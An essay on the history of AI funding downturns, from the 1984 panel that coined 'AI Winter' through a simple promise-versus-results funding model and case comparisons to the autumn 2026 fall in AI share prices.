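In 1984, when AI funding was more plentiful than it had been for years, the field's own conference held a panel discussion on whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing "deep unease" among researchers who remembered earlier years and worried that people expected too much of AI and that disaster would follow. He sketched a worst case for 1989 and said that some people called it the "AI Winter". The term dates from this panel, though his wording suggests that others were already using it.

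### What the panel predicted

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the panel's published transcript, does not contain the chain reaction described in a popular retelling. In that retelling, the panel predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was afraid of big companies, many of which were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected those groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and the companies' presidents to then complain to officials around the Secretary of Defense, bypassing DARPA.

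Schank had made the same kind of mistake. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he replied that he could do it all in ten years. By 1984 he had not done so, and he thought fifty years might not be enough.

Most of the panel expected something milder than a winter. Drew McDermott thought his own worst case was unlikely. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk". He criticised the belief that the field needed only faster systems running 30,000 rules, the number DARPA wanted from its general expert-system tool. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some makers of AI machines and expert systems to fail while government funding held steady or grew.

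| Worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA cancelled the vehicle in 1988, but the programme had its largest budget that year |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ran until 1992 and missed its main applications |
| Every start-up fails | LMI went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993; Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007 |
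| Texas Instruments and other big companies lose interest | Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines until about 1991 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | US government spending on AI research was 2.6 times as high in 1988 as in 1984 |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the winter was arriving "just as described" by the end of the decade. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* also finds the match almost exact, except that events took three years instead of five. Both overstate the match, because government money had not dried up by 1989, although the vehicle project had ended and the Lisp machine market had collapsed. Ohlander's forecast was more accurate for the first four years. His one error was to put the chance of another cut like the one that ended the speech programme at "nil". Two years later, DARPA's computing offices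 lost 31% of their budget.

The prediction about names came true most clearly. Senator recalls that proposals avoided the term AI and used substitutes such as "decision support". One member of the 1984 audience said that the AI group at a very large company was already trying to drop the term. According to A History of AI, Usama Fayyad, who was finishing a doctorate in AI in 1991, later recalled that no company would hire anyone from the field.

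### A model of the gap

A simple model shows how promises could cause a downturn while computers and programs keep improving. Suppose capability has a score, like a chess rating, that rises 4 points whenever a project's computing power doubles. Computing per dollar doubles every two years, so a project with a steady budget gains 2 points a year. The other rules are:

- Researchers promise 4 points a year. Moravec's recollection that nobody felt able to promise less than in the previous proposal is a reason to expect something like this.
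- Funders halve the budget when the promised score is 10 points ahead of the real one.
- They restore it when the real score reaches the old promise, and researchers then start promising again from wherever they are.

Both scores start at 20. The gap grows by 2 points a year, so the cut comes in year 5. In general it comes after *G* / (*p* − *r*) years, where *G* is the gap funders will tolerate, *p* is the yearly growth in promises and *r* is the yearly growth in results.

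Half the budget buys half the computing, which sets the project back by one doubling, or two years. The real score doesn't fall, because the project's programs still work on the computers it already owns. The score stays at 30 until year 7 and reaches the old promise of 40 in year 12, rather than in year 10 as it would have without the cut.

| Year | Computing per dollar | Computing per project | Real score | Promised score | Budget |
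|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | full |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.7, then 2.8 | 30 | 40 | halved |
| 7 | 11 | 5.7 | 30 | 40 | half |
| 12 | 64 | 32, then 64 | 40, then 44 | 40, then 44 | restored |
| 17 | 360 | 360, then 180 | 54 | 64 | halved |

A dollar buys 360 times as much computing by year 17, and the score never falls, but funders have cut the budget twice. The 4-point jump in year 12 comes entirely from the restored budget, but people at the time might well mistake it for a breakthrough and start promising more.

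The model's two cuts are 12 years apart, close to the 13 years between 1974 and 1987. This is not evidence for the model, because the starting numbers can be chosen to produce any spacing.

Better hardware may not delay funding cuts, because researchers who see faster progress may promise more. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months and promises stayed the same, the score would rise about 2.7 points a year and the first cut would move from year 5 to year 7.5. If researchers instead always promised twice their real rate of progress, the cut would come after 3.75 years.

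Outside events can also bring a cut forward. If a government short of money tolerates a gap of only 6 points, the first cut comes in year 3, even if the promises and results stay the same. The number of funders affects how sudden the downturn is. Ten equal funders with limits 2 points apart would leave one per year, while a single funder would withdraw all the money at once.

Halving the budget once delays progress by only two years, but halving the budget for each machine every two years cancels hardware progress completely. Moravec says roughly this happened to AI before 1990.

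### How well the model fits the cases

| Case | Promise and result | Main source of money | Outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | much less progress than people had hoped for | one research council | worry about costs |
| SRI's robots, 1974–75 | useful robots; still far off | DARPA | Congress's demand for military relevance |
| Speech, 1976 | 1,000 words by 1976; Harpy managed it | DARPA | new priorities at DARPA |
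| Expert systems, late 1980s | AI sales of $2–12 billion by 1990; about $400 million | many companies | none for the software; cheap workstations for Lisp machines |
| DARPA's vehicle, 1988 | 60 km/h; averaged 14 km/h on a road | DARPA | budget cuts in 1986 |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | translation and conversation; neither | Japan's government | none |
| Chess | a computer champion by 1967; it took until 1997 | Bell Laboratories, IBM and others | no downturn |

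The model fits expert systems and the vehicle fairly well. It probably fits SRI's robots too, although Congress would have put pressure on that work no matter what the robots' builders had promised.

The model fails most clearly on speech, where Harpy met its targets and DARPA stopped paying anyway. When asked in 1984, Ohlander blamed politics. He had not been at DARPA at the time, but people who had gave him the impression that the agency had sacrificed the programme to newer projects, while most of its AI funding "stayed intact". This agrees with the National Research Council's account of the leading laboratories.

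Missed expectations did not always end funding. A computer chess champion arrived thirty years later than Herbert Simon had predicted, but chess programmers still found sponsors. Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for about ten years, as planned, although the project failed to deliver its main intended applications.

Congress's attempt to shrink the deficit explains DARPA's 1986 cuts much better than disappointment with AI does. If officials had lost faith in AI, its research budget should have suffered most, but the cuts fell mainly on parallel computers. DARPA's autonomous land vehicle had also passed its first road test in 1985.

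The sudden cuts mostly came from a single funder, as the model predicts. Speech research survived DARPA's departure because more than a dozen other agencies were paying for voice technology. Haigh also cites research showing that AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Korean researchers worked with the same generation of computers and knew the same methods, so a downturn depended on who was funding the research, and neither slow hardware nor the failure of expert systems made one inevitable.

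A market with many buyers can still collapse if they all have the same problem. Buyers of expert-system software, for example, all had trouble maintaining its rules.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Gartner, a technology consultancy, produced the best-known general account of rising and falling expectations. Senator lists its five stages: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. He thinks it applies better to technologies than the economist Hyman Minsky's older scheme, in which a financial bubble ends in profit-taking and panic.

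The hype cycle gives no dates and no unit for measuring expectations, so it is hard to prove wrong. One claim that can be checked is that technologies pass through all five stages in order. Of the technologies covered here, most did not:

- **Chess programs** improved steadily for forty years and had no trough.
- **Relational databases** met early doubts, but in Haigh's account they then went from prototypes to a thriving industry.
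- **Lisp machines** had a peak and a trough but never recovered.
- **Neural networks** had two periods of enthusiasm and two of neglect before 2012. The cycle has room for one of each.
- **Expert systems** come closest, but their recovery happened largely inside other software and under other names.

This is a small sample, and histories of AI tend to leave out technologies that nobody got excited about, so a random sample might fit even worse. The curve is also misleading because it always ends with a useful product, which makes a trough look like a reason for patience. An investor who bought Symbolics shares in 1988 on that reasoning would have lost the money.

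### Expert systems and language models

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one in large language models. Both times, researchers and investors concentrated on a single method. At the field's main American conference, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles in 1980, and nine did in 1982. The equivalent count for language models was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference is much larger now, which explains some of the difference between the two periods but not how quickly the language-model count rose.

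Investment has grown even more. Senator puts spending on expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is over 80 times as large after inflation, though the two figures probably don't cover quite the same things.

Senator also describes a change in attitude during the 1980s that the gap model leaves out. Articles of the time implied that good AI scientists were scarce and could choose among sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably discouraged people who might have funded research later.

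Today's AI boom differs from the expert-system boom in two large ways. First, people had to write an expert system's rules by hand, but a language model learns from text on the internet. What it learns may be inaccurate and is hard to inspect, but the knowledge bottleneck that made expert systems so expensive has mostly gone. Second, small companies built Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. Some of the world's richest companies make today's AI chips, which work alongside ordinary computing equipment, so a cheaper general-purpose machine is less likely to make them suddenly obsolete.

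Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and money disappears, as with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly and people learn where the technology is useful. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism but doesn't rule out explosion.

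According to a finding cited in 2025, 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a downturn now seems more likely to come from disappointment with their earnings than with their abilities.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

That second kind of disappointment has already affected share prices. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, it entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the broader S&P 500 index fell 4.4%. The chip maker Nvidia was down 9% during the day and its rival AMD 15%.

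Much of the cause of the selloff in technology stocks was political. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links it to voters' rejection of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Interest rates had also risen since late summer, which made borrowing harder for smaller companies, and investors doubted that AI would earn back what it cost.

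Nvidia's shares fell another 7% on 4 December, which EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* attributes to worries that AI sales will not cover infrastructure costs.

None of these reports cites slower chips or weaker models as a cause. Spending on computing had just set a record. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late. NVIDIA announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company beat expectations in its first earnings call after Jensen Huang's resignation.

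This is not an AI winter so far. Investors have lost some confidence, but there is no sign yet of a general cut in AI funding. However, the spending figures are a little out of date, since both quarters ended before the election. The forecast in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* that nine cloud companies will increase their spending by 60% next year also predates the November fall.

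Lower share prices could still lead to spending cuts, most likely at companies that depend on outside money. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, had each lost at least half their market value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was the highest ever. The four giants are safer because they have large profits from other businesses. But a few companies now supply most of the money, much as DARPA once did, and under the model a change of mind among them would probably affect funding quickly.

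A funding cut would also slow progress in computing more than it did in the 1970s. Since 2010, most of the growth in the computing power used to train leading models has come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. If both stopped growing, that computing power would increase by about 40% a year instead of more than quadrupling, even with chips improving as fast as ever.

### Can the model explain anything it likes?

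Researchers nearly always promise more than they deliver, so a historian can find a broken promise to blame for any funding cut. Nobody knows how large a gap between promises and results funders will tolerate until they stop tolerating it. Blaming broken promises would therefore fit any downturn, whatever its actual cause.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote XCON, raised a related doubt at the 1984 panel. He considered four mistakes people might make about AI: overestimating which tasks it could do, thinking a day's training was enough to build a system, expecting every project to succeed, and expecting a successful system never to make errors. In each case, he thought disappointed people would become better informed and keep paying as long as some systems were useful.

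He was partly right. Digital kept XCON and American Express kept its credit system because both saved money. But he underestimated the difficulty of training. He doubted that managers would turn against AI because their new staff took longer than expected to train, but according to Haigh, the difficulty of building up these skills ruined the market for expert-system software.

The model would be easier to test if people recorded promises, deadlines and budgets before knowing the outcome. It would be hard to defend if funders regularly cut projects that had kept their promises, or if fields that promised little lost as much money as AI did. Funders have done the first at least once, in speech research. The Mansfield Amendment could be used to test the second, because it applied to every science the military funded. If AI lost no larger a share of its military funding than, say, materials research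 did, its broken promises probably had little to do with the American cuts of the 1970s.

The present boom is a clearer test of whether the gap between promises and results drives funding, because companies are publishing their spending plans and investors are watching their revenue. The gap does not drive funding if AI companies miss their revenue forecasts by a wide margin and funding continues for years, or if they meet their forecasts and funding stops.
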